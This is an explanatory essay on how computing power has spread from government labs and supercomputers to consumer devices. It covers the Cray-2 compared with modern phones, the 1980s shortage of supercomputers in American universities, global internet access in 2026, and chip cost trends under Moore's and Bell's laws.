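# How computing capacity spreads from frontier institutions to consumers

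## What does it mean for computing capacity to spread?

Computing capacity, or compute for short, is the rate at which machines can carry out operations, or the total number of operations available for a task. For decades, government laboratories, universities and a few big companies had the largest amounts, and comparable amounts later became available in pocket-sized devices. In 1985 the fastest computer in the world was the Cray-2, with a peak speed of 1.9 billion operations per second, according to *A supercomputing journey inspired by curiosity* by HPE, which now owns Cray. Its first customer was the National Magnetic Fusion Energy Computer Center. Time's *Computers*, a report on the first production model at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, gives the price as $17.6 million.

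The iPhone 16 Pro, released in 2024, performs about 2,289 billion operations per second, according to specifications collected in *iOS as Acceleration* (Chen, 2025). That is about 1,200 times as many as the Cray-2. Apple (2026) claims that its newer iPhone 18 Pro has up to 40% faster graphics than the previous year's model, and MacRumors (2026) found that early benchmark results broadly match the claim.

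The factor of 1,200 somewhat overstates the phone's advantage. The Cray-2 worked with 64-bit numbers, which carry about sixteen significant digits, while most of the phone's speed comes from a graphics processor that handles shorter ones. *Fast matrix multiplication* (2026), which tested a related Mac chip, notes that Apple's graphics processors have no 64-bit arithmetic. Commenting on a Hackaday comparison of the two machines, a former Cray employee objected that the Cray's memory system, which kept numbers streaming into the processors, mattered more than the processors did. The article itself put the phone only "slightly" ahead because of a thousandfold unit error, which other readers caught. Even so, the phone is faster. In 2011 Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee ran the same standard test on an iPad 2 and concluded that the tablet would match a four-processor Cray-2. He estimated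 its speed at 1.5 to 1.65 billion operations per second (insideHPC, *Dongarra Runs LINPACK on the iPad2*, 2011).

### Counting operations

The operations in these figures are floating-point operations. A FLOP is a single operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers like 3.5 and 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of operations a machine does each second, so a FLOP count relates to FLOP/s as distance relates to speed. Many writers spell the speed "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international rules on AI, uses FLOP for the calculations that go into building a model and FLOPS for the speed of the hardware.

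A phone that runs at 2.3 trillion FLOP/s for an hour performs about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The largest AI training runs probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The phone would need about 1.4 million years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP. The Safety Report's glossary uses "compute" more broadly, to mean hardware, software and infrastructure together. That definition fairly describes what a developer has to buy, but it doesn't provide a number for comparison.

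A chip also has several speeds, because short numbers take less circuitry to multiply than long ones. Nvidia's A100, a data-center chip, peaks at 19.5 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. *LOw-cOst yet High-Performant Sparse Matrix-Matrix Multiplication on Arm SME Architectures* (2025) compares these speeds with those of the processor cores in Apple's M4 Pro, a personal-computer chip, which reach 1.0, 8.3 and 33.3 trillion. The A100 is about 19 times as fast on 64-bit and 8-bit numbers and about 38 times as fast on 16-bit numbers.

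All of those are peak speeds, and real work runs slower. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, reached 2.198 exaflop/s (an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s) on the benchmark behind the twice-yearly TOP500 (2026) ranking, about 80% of its theoretical peak. On a second benchmark, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic, it reached 22 petaflop/s, or 1% of its TOP500 result (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

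Price-performance is the number of operations per second, or of total operations, that a dollar buys. The first production Cray-2 provided about 108 FLOP/s per dollar, without adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips rose about 2.5-fold after inflation between early 2023 and the end of 2025, from about 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. Bit-operations weight each operation by the length of its numbers in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts as eight.

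Data centers use a mix of chips, so their capacity is often measured in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The number of H100-equivalents is the number of chips multiplied by the ratio of each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers to the H100's. For example, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* lists Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The unit is based on chips' published specifications, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy.

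### The frontier and the distance behind it

The frontier consists of the most powerful machines or AI models at a given date, whoever holds them. The Cray-2 was at the frontier in 1985 but is far behind it now. LineShine led the TOP500 in November 2026, though that ranking covers only machines whose owners submit a result and omits many AI data centers.

The largest data centers belong to the hyperscalers, a group usually defined as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, and sometimes Oracle. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that their demand for AI hardware has pushed traditional supercomputers into the background. Only 27 of the 500 systems on the November list were new, the lowest turnover in the list's history.

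Shipments, the number of new devices supplied each year, also differ from the installed base, the number in use at a given date. If people in a country buy 10 million phones a year and keep each one for four years, the installed base is 40 million. If shipments then drop by 20% to 8 million for one year, the installed base falls by only 5%, to 38 million.

The hardware lag is the number of years between a frontier machine reaching some performance and a consumer device reaching it. If a supercomputer first reaches a certain speed in 1990 and a laptop reaches it in 2010, the hardware lag is twenty years. That laptop may be expensive and rare at first. The adoption lag is the number of additional years until a stated share of people own a device that fast. If half of all households have one by 2016, the adoption lag for that share is six years.

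AI depends on more than hardware speed, because someone first has to make the model. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Inference is running the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the Safety Report, and consumer hardware contributes little to it. Chen wired an iPhone 16 to a desktop computer from 2013 and cut the training time of a modest image-recognition model by 44%, but found the phone impractical for training language models.

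Consumer hardware can run a model that someone else has trained, if the developer makes it available to download. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, is one whose parameters anyone may download and run. The capability lag is the time between a frontier AI model reaching a given level of performance on a test and a model that runs on consumer hardware reaching it. If a frontier model first passes an exam in January 2025 and a model that fits on a gaming PC first passes it in March 2026, the lag is fourteen months. The Safety Report estimates that the leading closed models are less than one year ahead of the leading open-weight ones, but this differs from the capability lag because many open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has.

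### Owning, renting and using a service

"Access to computing" can mean at least three things. A person can use DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company, by downloading it and running it on their own machine if the machine is large enough, by running it on a rented server, or by typing into an app. These options give the person different amounts of control over the computer, even though the model's answers may well be the same.

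The owner of a computer decides what it runs and who sees the data. The Safety Report points out that people who run an open-weight model on their own devices don't have to send sensitive data to anyone else's servers, and that developers can't recall the weights after releasing them. But owning a modern consumer device gives less control than owning a Cray did. Hackaday's article observes that a Cray-2 buyer could run any software and modify much of the operating system, whereas Apple restricts what an iPhone will run. One reader replied that anyone with a Mac can compile and load their own programs. Chen found further limits on an iPhone 11 Pro. The phone has 4 GB of memory, but its operating system can shut down an app that uses more than about 2 GB. Under sustained work, the phone also heated up and, within minutes, slowed down to prevent damage.

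Renting computing capacity divides control between the customer and the provider. Under the US government's standard definition, *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a customer who rents raw infrastructure chooses the operating system and storage and can run any software. The provider keeps the physical machines, meters their use, and generally does not tell the customer exactly where they are. The customer can scale up and down at will, and so can spend an afternoon using a machine they could not afford to buy. Frontier AI companies also rent, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the compute that developers use separately from the compute they own.

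With a service, the customer gives up nearly all of this. In Mell and Grance's definition, the customer controls at most a few personal settings, and not the operating system, the storage or even the features of the application. Their example is web-based email, and a chatbot works the same way. Someone using a good chatbot on an old phone has the use of a great deal of computing power but holds almost none of it. Some AI companies offer a little more control. They may let a customer's own software send requests to the model, or let the customer fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose). The company still runs the model, though, and can alter it, refuse a request or close the account.

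### The top machine, the typical device and the consumer share

Whether computing capacity is spreading depends on whether one measures the most powerful single machine, the device a typical person has, or consumers' share of the world's total. Related figures changed at very different rates in 2026. LineShine led the TOP500 in November with the same 2.198 exaflop/s as in June. Apple's newest phone gained up to 40% in graphics performance. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute capacity, most of it in data centers, grew 2.6 times in a year.

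The newest iPhone is a poor guide to what a typical person owns, because people keep their phones for years and mid-range phones are much slower. Chen lists the Snapdragon 6 Gen 1, a 2022 chip for mid-range Android phones, at 0.346 trillion FLOP/s, less than a sixth of the iPhone 16 Pro's speed.

The world's total computing capacity depends on how many machines there are as well as how fast each one is. *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (Hilbert and López, 2011) estimates that the general-purpose computers of 2007 had a combined capacity of 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second, after growth of 58% a year since 1986. (An instruction is any step a processor takes, so the figure does not convert neatly into FLOP/s.) Hilbert's page on the study also estimates that Watson, the IBM supercomputer that competed on the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, made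 up about 0.001% of the world's capacity that year.

Typical devices can improve every year while consumers' share of total computing capacity falls. Suppose 1,000 people each own a device that does 1 unit of work per second, and one company owns five large machines that each do 200, so consumers hold half of the total. Devices then get 20% faster every year, and the company doubles its number of machines every year without building a bigger one.

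| Year | Largest machine | Typical device | All devices | All company machines | Consumer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 1.20 | 1,200 | 2,000 | 38% |
| 2 | 200 | 1.44 | 1,440 | 4,000 | 26% |
| 3 | 200 | 1.73 | 1,728 | 8,000 | 18% |

After three years, everyone's device is 73% faster, and the largest machine has gone from 200 times as powerful as a personal device to about 116 times. Yet consumers' share of total computing capacity has dropped from half to 18%. If C is the capacity of all consumer devices and D that of all other machines, the consumer share is C / (C + D). This depends only on the ratio of D to C, so it falls whenever D grows faster than C, however fast C is growing.

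Conversely, the consumer share can rise without any device getting faster. If every machine kept its year 0 speed and another 1,000 people bought their first device, that share would rise from half to two thirds.

The share also leaves out who uses the machines. In year 3, the company might spend all 8,000 of its units answering questions that the 1,000 owners type into their devices. The owners would then benefit from nearly all the computing capacity but depend on the company for 82% of it.

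## How did computers pass from governments and universities to billions of people?

Until the mid-1970s, nearly all computer users relied on machines that belonged to institutions. More people then came to own computers, first home computers and then phones. Since the 2000s, though, much of what people do on their own devices has again run on company-owned machines. At every step, some people gained access much sooner than others, and for about a decade American university researchers were among those waiting.

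### Institutional machines and the queue

ENIAC, which the University of Pennsylvania unveiled in February 1946, cost the US Army nearly half a million dollars. The Army wanted it for computing artillery firing tables, but its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. In 1951 the Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC I and used it to process part of the 1950 census. Remington Rand, the manufacturer, sold 46 of them at more than a million dollars each. Most went to government agencies and very large companies, and people outside those institutions had no way to use one.

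Universities got computers partly through discounts. In 1954 IBM began shipping the 650, a smaller machine that rented for about $3,250 a month. IBM cut the rent by up to 60% for universities that taught computing courses. It made almost 2,000 of the machines.

Even at a university with a computer, most users never touched it. They punched a program onto cards and handed the deck to an operator, who ran it in a batch with other people's programs to keep the expensive machine busy. Users waited hours or until the next day for a printout, so a single mistyped character could delay their work by a day.

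Frontier institutions were surprisingly slow to offer interactive computing, in which a user types a command and sees the response. *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax, 1982) reproduced a history of the machines at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, a federally funded center in Colorado. The center's scientists could submit jobs over telephone lines from 1972, but general users could not work interactively until March 1981.

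Time-sharing had solved that problem for smaller machines twenty years earlier. A person at a keyboard spends most of the time thinking or typing, so a computer that switches between users many times a second can serve dozens of them while each feels like the only user. Fernando Corbató's group at MIT demonstrated the Compatible Time-Sharing System (CTSS) in November 1961. A few years later it served about 30 people at once on an IBM mainframe that cost around $3 million.

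MIT's users were mostly researchers. John Kemeny and Thomas Kurtz, two mathematicians at Dartmouth College, wanted every student to use a computer, including those studying history or literature. They designed a simple programming language, BASIC, and ran the first programs in it on their own time-sharing system on May 1, 1964. Students could use the system for free, much as they used the library, and Dartmouth later connected other colleges and some high schools by telephone. But most schools had no comparable system, and Dartmouth admitted only men as undergraduates until 1972.

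### Minicomputers

In 1965 Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) started selling the PDP-8 for $18,000. A single laboratory could afford one and no longer had to ask a computing center for time. DEC's VAX-11/780, from 1978, was far more capable and cost about $300,000.

Gordon Bell led computer engineering at DEC before he joined the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic academic research. In 1986 he explained why scientists bought DEC's VAX computers, in papers collected in Computer History Museum's *CISE NSF Centers for ASC division* (2017). A Cray-1 supercomputer cost $6 million, twenty times as much as a VAX. It was 80 times as fast on a standard test, though Bell thought 20 to 40 times was a fairer estimate. But the average Cray user got only an hour or two on it each week, and a scientist could do the same amount of computing by running a VAX for 20 to 160 hours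 a week.

Bell also compared the machines a scientist might use in 1986 by estimating how long each would take to do a job that took an hour on one processor of a Cray X-MP, the Cray-1's successor.

| Machine | Price | Time for the job |
|---|---|---|
| Cray X-MP/48 supercomputer (one of its four processors) | $15 million | 1 hour |
| SCS-40 mini-supercomputer | $650,000 | 3.7 hours |
| Sun-3/200 workstation | $60,000 | 57 hours |
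| VAX-11/780 minicomputer | $300,000 | 180 hours |

These times exclude waiting, which was shorter on the smaller machines. A shared Cray typically returned the results of a 15-minute job after two hours, so a user with an SCS-40 down the hall might well have finished first. The smaller machines helped people who had many modest problems, but they did little for someone whose problem needed hundreds of Cray hours and nothing for people outside research or business.

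### Computers and consoles at home

The Altair 8800 was the first computer to sell to many individuals. A small company in New Mexico began selling it as a kit in 1975 for about $400. Buyers had to assemble it and enter programs by flipping switches. Two years later Apple sold the Apple II ready-made for $1,298. IBM followed in August 1981 with the Personal Computer, which cost $1,565 without a monitor or disk drive. Many of these machines came with a version of BASIC, so a generation of home users first learned to program in the language Dartmouth had created for students.

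Ownership grew slowly for a product with so much publicity. US Census Bureau surveys show how long it took.

| Year | US households with a computer |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 8% |
| 1989 | 15% |
| 1993 | 23% |
| 1997 | 37% |
| 2000 | 51% |
| 2003 | 62% |

In 2000, nineteen years after IBM introduced its PC, half of American households had a computer. Ownership rose with income, from nearly three in ten families with incomes below $25,000 to nearly nine in ten with incomes of $75,000 or more. By 2018, the Census Bureau found that 78% of American households had a desktop or laptop and 84% had a smartphone. Worldwide, only about half of households had a computer in 2019.

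Games consoles put processors into many homes that had no other computer. The Atari VCS cost $199 in 1977, a fraction of the price of an Apple II, and Sony eventually sold more than 150 million PlayStation 2 consoles, which came out in 2000. But a console's maker decides what it runs, so buyers cannot freely program the hardware they own. The PlayStation 3 was an exception for a few years because Sony let owners install another operating system. The US Air Force used this option to wire 1,760 of the consoles into a supercomputer in 2010, the same year that Sony withdrew the option.

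### The supercomputer famine in American universities

While home computers were spreading, American universities were losing access to the fastest machines. PCs could not replace those machines. Bell calculated that the PC AT/370, a high-end IBM model from the mid-1980s, was 818 times slower than a Cray.

University computing had relied on subsidies, two of which ended at about the same time. NSF closed its program for university computing facilities in 1972, and IBM stopped its generous academic discounts under pressure from competitors and the Justice Department. The CDC 7600, the most advanced scientific computer of the early 1970s, was never installed on an American campus, although researchers at several foreign universities could use one.

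Lax, a mathematician at New York University, chaired the panel that documented the results in 1982. The Defense Department and NSF sponsored the panel, and more than a hundred people from government, industry and universities attended its workshop that June. Its partial inventory of top-class machines, including some on order, lists 42 in the United States. Eleven of those were for weapons research at three national laboratories, oil companies had five, and universities had four. The inventory also lists six at universities in West Germany, France and Britain.

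Larry Smarr, an astrophysicist at the University of Illinois, described how this affected individual scientists in a paper for the panel, "The Supercomputer Famine in American Universities". He wanted to simulate black holes and colliding stars, but the machines that could do so were at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Some colleagues took jobs there, while he and others went to the Max Planck Institute near Munich, which had a Cray-1 for physics and astrophysics. He noted that even employees of the laboratories could often get more Cray time for astrophysics in Germany than at home. Time's *Matriculating at Supercomputer U* quoted him on the irony of crossing the Atlantic to use an American-made computer.

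Visiting was a poor way to do science. A stay lasted from a few days to a few months, so people worked hundred-hour weeks and had little time to think about one result before computing the next. Many could not look at their output until they had left. Smarr cited a rule, attributed to the physicist Edward Teller, that the hardest problems of the day need at least 100 hours on the fastest computer available. Hardly any visitor could get that much computer time in a year.

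The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that no American university had had such an advanced machine for basic research. That was a slight exaggeration, since Minnesota, Purdue and Colorado State had each bought one by late 1982. Access also varied by field. Federal agencies paid for shared machines in fusion and atmospheric research. Fusion researchers could log in to a center at Livermore over a fast network, and more than 900 people from 80 institutions had used the atmospheric center's computers in the previous year. Chemists and astronomers who relied on individual research grants had to weigh spending on computer time against salaries for students and staff.

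Lax's panel also found that some supercomputers were underused while leading scientists were clamoring for access. The shortage was therefore partly one of money and connections, and buying more machines alone would not have ended it. The panel recommended a national program with four parts: access through fast networks, research on software and algorithms, training, and the development of new supercomputers. It suggested several ways to provide access, including expanding existing centers and setting up new ones at universities.

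Some contributors doubted that universities needed big new centers. Robert Gillespie of the University of Washington, who had consulted faculty in several sciences, suggested linking universities to existing machines by satellite instead of buying another. Kenneth Wilson, a Cornell physicist who won the Nobel Prize that year, wanted small local systems to provide most everyday computing. Each would serve roughly one department and need only one manager, perhaps with some student help. He warned that large computing centers come to resist change and draw trained people away from industry.

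In January 1983 the government formed another panel, which wrote FCCSET's *Recommended Government Actions to Retain U.S. Leadership in Supercomputers* (1983). One of the three working groups that grew out of the panel dealt with access. That year, Smarr and seven colleagues sent NSF an unsolicited proposal for a center at Illinois, which eventually became NCSA, according to the center's own account. The fusion center at Livermore also gave 5% of its time to other fields funded by the Energy Department, according to NERSC's *50 Years of Supercomputing for Science*.

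NSF began by buying time on computers it did not own. According to *Report of the Task Force* (Bement, Kollman and colleagues, 1995), this phase supplied more than 5,000 hours to over 200 projects at 80 institutions. NSF asked Congress for $20 million for the 1985 fiscal year and received $41.46 million. In February 1985 it announced it would spend $200 million over five years on four centers, which would connect to about 30 other schools. Grainger College of Engineering's *Did you know* (2017) lists them as the John von Neumann Center at Princeton, the San Diego Supercomputer Center, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at Illinois and the Cornell Theory Center. A fifth, in Pittsburgh, followed in 1986.

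The new centers were much bigger than the stopgap. A planning chart from March 1987, among Bell's papers at the Computer History Museum, puts NSF's capacity at about two Cray-1s in the first phase and forty in the second. The centers also inherited methods from the laboratories. Illinois and San Diego both adopted CTSS, the operating system the fusion center used on its Crays. MIT's CTSS was a different system with the same purpose.

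By the mid-1990s the centers had 7,000 to 8,000 users a year, and more than 21,000 people had held accounts. Graduate students outnumbered professors. Bement and colleagues found that about 8% of users received some 80% of the computer time. They approved, arguing that the centers existed for problems that nobody could solve elsewhere. Boards of scientists reviewed requests and decided who got time. Bell had estimated in 1986 that an hour a day on a Cray, enough for one average large project, amounted to a subsidy of about $100,000 a year.

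The number of users peaked in 1992 and then fell, even as total use grew faster than before. The number fell partly because the centers encouraged people with smaller problems to move to workstations, which had become nearly as fast for many calculations and had no queue. Small users had thus largely moved to the local machines Wilson preferred, but the heaviest users still needed the centers.

Three of the five centers eventually lost their NSF funding. The Princeton center had committed to a new supercomputer from ETA and closed after the company failed. In 1997 NSF replaced the program with two partnerships and began to phase out its funding for Cornell and Pittsburgh (NSF 1997). More than forty years after Lax's panel met, *Retrospective on the Lax Report* concludes that networks and access have improved but that training and the upkeep of scientific software still fall short.

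American researchers at rich universities got supercomputers because a group of scientists lobbied for them and Congress paid, not simply because the technology matured. Universities have since fallen behind again in AI.

### The web, phones and rented machines

The NSF center in Illinois affected far more people than its own users when it released Mosaic in 1993. This browser displayed text and pictures together and ran on ordinary PCs. The web came from CERN, the European physics laboratory, which made its web software free for anyone to use the same year. Bement and colleagues credited Mosaic and the products based on it with greatly expanding interest in the internet.

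The web let people use distant computers without an account, an operator or any knowledge of programming. But they still needed a computer and a connection, and in 2005 only about a billion people, 16% of the world's population, were online. Most of them lived in rich countries.

Smartphones brought computers to billions of people. Apple's first iPhone went on sale in June 2007 for $499 with a two-year contract, and Android phones from Google's partners, many of them much cheaper, followed from late 2008. By October 2023, about 4.3 billion people, or 54% of the world's population, owned a smartphone, according to GSMA (2023), the trade body of mobile operators. Smartphones took sixteen years to reach half of humanity, less time than the PC took to reach half of American households. Equal percentages of people and households do not mean equal access, because a phone belongs to one person,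 whereas a family shares a household PC.

Phones rely heavily on computers elsewhere, and so do many of the companies that write software for them. In August 2006 Amazon began to rent out virtual machines for ten cents an hour. At least three American companies were already running supercomputers for paying customers in 1982, but Lax's panel found that academics made little use of such services because they lacked money, expected high prices and had no fast network. By 2006 fast networks existed, and a customer could start with a dollar and a payment card. Someone without a card, or without the skill to set up a server, could still only use what others had built.

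AI chatbots removed the need for that skill too. OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free web page in November 2022, and in October 2025 the company said it had 800 million weekly users. They type questions in ordinary language into a computer that belongs to an institution, much as students in the 1960s typed programs at time-sharing terminals. Access now depends mainly on having a phone and an internet connection.

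### Who was online in 2026, and who was not

An estimated 6.3 billion people, 76% of the world's population, used the internet in 2026, according to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. That was up from 6.1 billion in 2025, and it left 2 billion people offline. The global average combines very different places:

| Group | Share using the internet |
|---|---|
| High-income countries | 93% |
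| Low-income countries | 32% |
| Urban residents | 82% |
| Rural residents | 63% |
| Men | 79% |
| Women | 74% |
| People aged 15 to 24 | 86% |
| Everyone else | 74% |

Country income makes by far the largest difference to whether people are connected. Use also varies among those who are. A mobile broadband subscription in a high-income country carries about 20 gigabytes a month, roughly six times as much as one in a low-income country.

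GSMA (2026) gives a much lower figure than ITU. It counts 4.8 billion people who use mobile internet on their own device and 3.4 billion who do not use mobile internet. ITU counts anyone who has been online recently on any device, including an office computer or a relative's phone. *Billions still offline despite mobile internet surge*, a news report on GSMA's figures for the previous year, mentions another 710 million people who went online through shared phones. GSMA's categories for that year add up to the world population without these 710 million, so its "offline" total appears to include them. ITU's number is the better guide to how many people can reach a website or a chatbot at all. GSMA's is more useful for estimating how many have a device at hand whenever they need it.

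In poor countries, more people own a phone than use the internet. ITU estimates that 84% of people aged ten and over own a mobile phone of some kind, ranging from 57% in low-income countries to more than 95% in high-income ones. GSMA's *Trends in mobile internet connectivity* reports 250 million new smartphone owners in 2024, but also that many people in low- and middle-income countries still depend on simple phones, older 3G smartphones or shared devices. In these countries, 64% of women have a smartphone, compared with 73% of men, according to TelecomLead's *GSMA Report*. That is about 210 million fewer women than men.

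Lack of network coverage explains little of the gap in mobile internet use. The ITU estimates that about 97% of people live within reach of a 3G signal or better. GSMA calculates that 3.1 billion people have mobile broadband coverage but do not use it. In its surveys in low- and middle-income countries, the biggest obstacle is the cost of a handset, followed by a lack of digital skills. In Africa, mobile broadband covers 92% of the population, but only 28% use it on their own device, according to Telecompaper's *GSMA highlights 64% mobile internet usage gap in Africa* (2026).

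At the end of 2025, the cheapest internet-capable handset cost the poorest fifth of people in low- and middle-income countries 44% of an average month's income, and 76% in Sub-Saharan Africa. GSMA estimates that a $20 smartphone could have been affordable for around 2.2 billion people who live within range of a network, but rising memory prices have made that price unattainable, and worldwide phone shipments are falling. GSMA's members sell mobile service and would profit from cheaper phones, so its forecasts call for some caution, though its handset prices call for less. About 160 million people started using mobile internet on their own device in 2025, down from 190 million the year before.

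People who still lack access are in a different position from the researchers who lacked it in 1982. Smarr could fly to Munich and use a Cray, whereas about two thirds of the people who live within range of mobile broadband but don't use it have no mobile phone at all.

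## Why do consumer devices catch up with old frontier machines?

A phone can compute faster than a Cray-2 because the cost of a calculation has fallen almost continuously since the 1940s. For much of that time, engineers lowered it by making transistors smaller. Smaller transistors need expensive factories, and people who bought PCs, games consoles and phones provided much of the money for them. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, now earns nearly all its revenue from data centers instead, so it is unclear whether consumer devices will keep catching up.

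### How sales pay for better chips

A transistor is an electronic switch, and a modern processor has billions of them on a small piece of silicon. If a manufacturer halves the area of each transistor, twice as many fit on the same silicon. Processing the silicon then costs more, but usually not twice as much, so each transistor becomes cheaper. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a given area was doubling every year. People now usually quote Moore's law as a doubling every 18 to 24 months.

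Until about 2004, transistors needed proportionally less power as they shrank. Designers could double the number on a chip, and run them faster, without the chip getting hotter. When this relationship, called Dennard scaling, broke down, clock speeds stalled. Designers then put several processors, or cores, on one chip, which speeds up a program only if its work can be split into parts that run at the same time.

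A chip company has to spend a great deal before it sells anything. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) cites an industry estimate that a factory for the newest generation of chips cost about $7 billion in 2017, and calculates that the cost of such a factory had risen 11% a year for 25 years. Steve Scott of Nvidia put the cost of developing a high-performance processor at about a billion dollars in *How Your Retina Screen is Helping Make Supercomputers More Powerful than Ever* (Pavlus, 2012).

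These costs are nearly the same whether the company sells many chips or few. If it spends $1 billion on a design and sells 20,000 processors to supercomputer centers, each one has to bring in $50,000 to recover that money. If it sells 100 million to phone makers, $10 each is enough.

Manufacturers also cut costs as they gain experience. Gordon Bell, the engineer who compared Crays with VAXes in 1986, estimated in *Bell's Law For the Birth and Death of Computer Classes* (2008) that the cost of making a unit falls by 10% to 15% each time the total number made doubles. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would therefore cut the unit cost by 65% to 80%.

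Lower prices attract more buyers, whose money pays for the next factory and the next design. Thompson and Spanuth trace how this cycle took processors from a few military and space uses to more than two billion PCs. Intel alone spent $183 billion on research and factories in about a decade, far more than supercomputer users could have paid.

By Bell's account, the number of components on a chip rose about a hundredfold per decade, so circuits that once filled a cabinet could later fit on a board and eventually on part of one chip. Consumer devices catch up only with old frontier machines because the builders of new ones also buy better chips, and they buy thousands at a time.

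### The price record

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) has the longest record of computing costs. Nordhaus, a Yale economist, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, including mechanical calculators and abacuses. He expressed speed relative to a person working by hand, who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. At that rate, a million computations take 278 hours. He measured later machines with a series of harder tests and linked the results.

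| Period | Typical cost of a million computations (2006 dollars) |
|---|---|
| By hand | $458 |
| 1900–1939 | $92 |
| 1940s | $26 |
| 1960s | $0.034 |
| 1980s | $0.000047 |
| 2000–2006 | $0.00000000014 |

The cost of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of that decline came after a break in the trend that Nordhaus dates to around 1944. The cost fell about 31% a year from 1945 to 1980 and 47% a year after that (converted from his logarithmic rates). The amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years in the earlier period and about every year in the later one.

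The rapid decline began two decades before Moore made his observation, when computers still used vacuum tubes, so shrinking transistors cannot explain all of it. Engineers also moved from relays to tubes, then to transistors, and then to whole processors on a chip. Nordhaus thinks his figures may understate the progress, because a modern computer does many things that no earlier machine could do at any price.

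The decline later slowed sharply for the processors that run most software. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends the record to 2022. It separately examines central processing units (CPUs), which can do almost any kind of calculation, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many similar calculations at once. The table converts the paper's results into ordinary percentages.

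| Period | Yearly fall in cost, CPUs | Yearly fall in cost, GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | – |
| 2005–2015 | 19% | 28% (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 17% |

The CPU figures come mostly from tests of high-end servers, so they are only a rough guide to PCs and phones. They are also averages of four tests that disagree. On the test of how quickly a machine finishes a single floating-point job, computing became more expensive after 2015. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand for AI and the chip shortages of the pandemic may have contributed, though the slowdown started before the pandemic.

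AI chips have improved much faster. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its page of current estimates, *Trends in AI* (2026), still gave this rate in November 2026. At that rate, the cost of a given level of performance falls 33% a year, about what Nordhaus found for 1945 to 1980. But performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024. Nvidia's Blackwell generation then arrived, and performance per dollar began to roughly double each year.

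A new chip can be better value than an old one and still cost more. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, and is roughly 200 times as powerful. That is a bargain for a cloud company that can keep a GB300 busy all day, but someone with $500 to spend doesn't benefit until a manufacturer sells a smaller chip with the same technology.

Buyers also don't receive the whole benefit of lower production costs. Nvidia kept about 75 cents of each dollar of revenue after the direct costs of its products in the quarter to October 2026, according to *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026). Google designs its own chips and pays partners to manufacture them. Epoch AI estimates that one of these chips, the TPU v6e, gives Google about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as a GB300 gives Nvidia's customers.

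### Bell's law

Manufacturers used cheaper transistors to build new kinds of smaller computer, not only more powerful mainframes. Bell proposed that a new class of computer appears about once a decade. As The Next Platform's *Gordon Bell* summarizes his law, each new and cheaper class forms around a new way of programming, a new network and a new user interface, and it brings new uses and a new industry.

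New classes of computer appear when designers try to build the smallest useful machine rather than the most powerful one at the usual price. These computers are slower than existing machines, but they sell to people who could not have bought one before. They improve every year, and eventually some users of the more expensive class find them good enough and switch. Those purchases increase the new class's sales volume and lower its costs further, while the older class loses the sales it needs to keep up.

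Minicomputers fit this description well. DEC's PDP-8 cost a small fraction of what a mainframe did, and customers mostly built it into other equipment, which few people would have done with a mainframe. According to Bell, machines with several microprocessors had displaced minicomputers by about 1990.

PCs also fit this pattern, although they started almost by accident. In 1971 Intel needed a chip for a Japanese calculator, the Busicom. Instead of designing a special circuit, as was customary, it made a small general-purpose processor and programmed it to work as a calculator. Successors of that chip powered the Altair and the IBM PC. In 1979 the spreadsheet VisiCalc gave office workers a reason to want an Apple II. PCs later replaced nearly all the workstations that dozens of companies had built for engineers, because the mass market made PC parts so cheap. Bell thought IBM had delayed the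 PC by a decade by choosing an Intel processor that could use only a megabyte of memory. Cheap chips made the PC possible, but when it became useful also depended on software and memory.

Smartphones are a more mixed case. In January 2008, half a year after the first iPhone went on sale, Bell predicted that phones would become the personal computer for most of the four billion people who had no PC. The forecast was good, since most people in the world now own a smartphone. But the first iPhone was not a cheaper class of machine, since even with a contract it cost more than the least expensive PCs, which sold for under $400. People bought it because they could carry it everywhere, and much cheaper phones followed. Phones have not replaced PCs either, as most American households kept a desktop or laptop.

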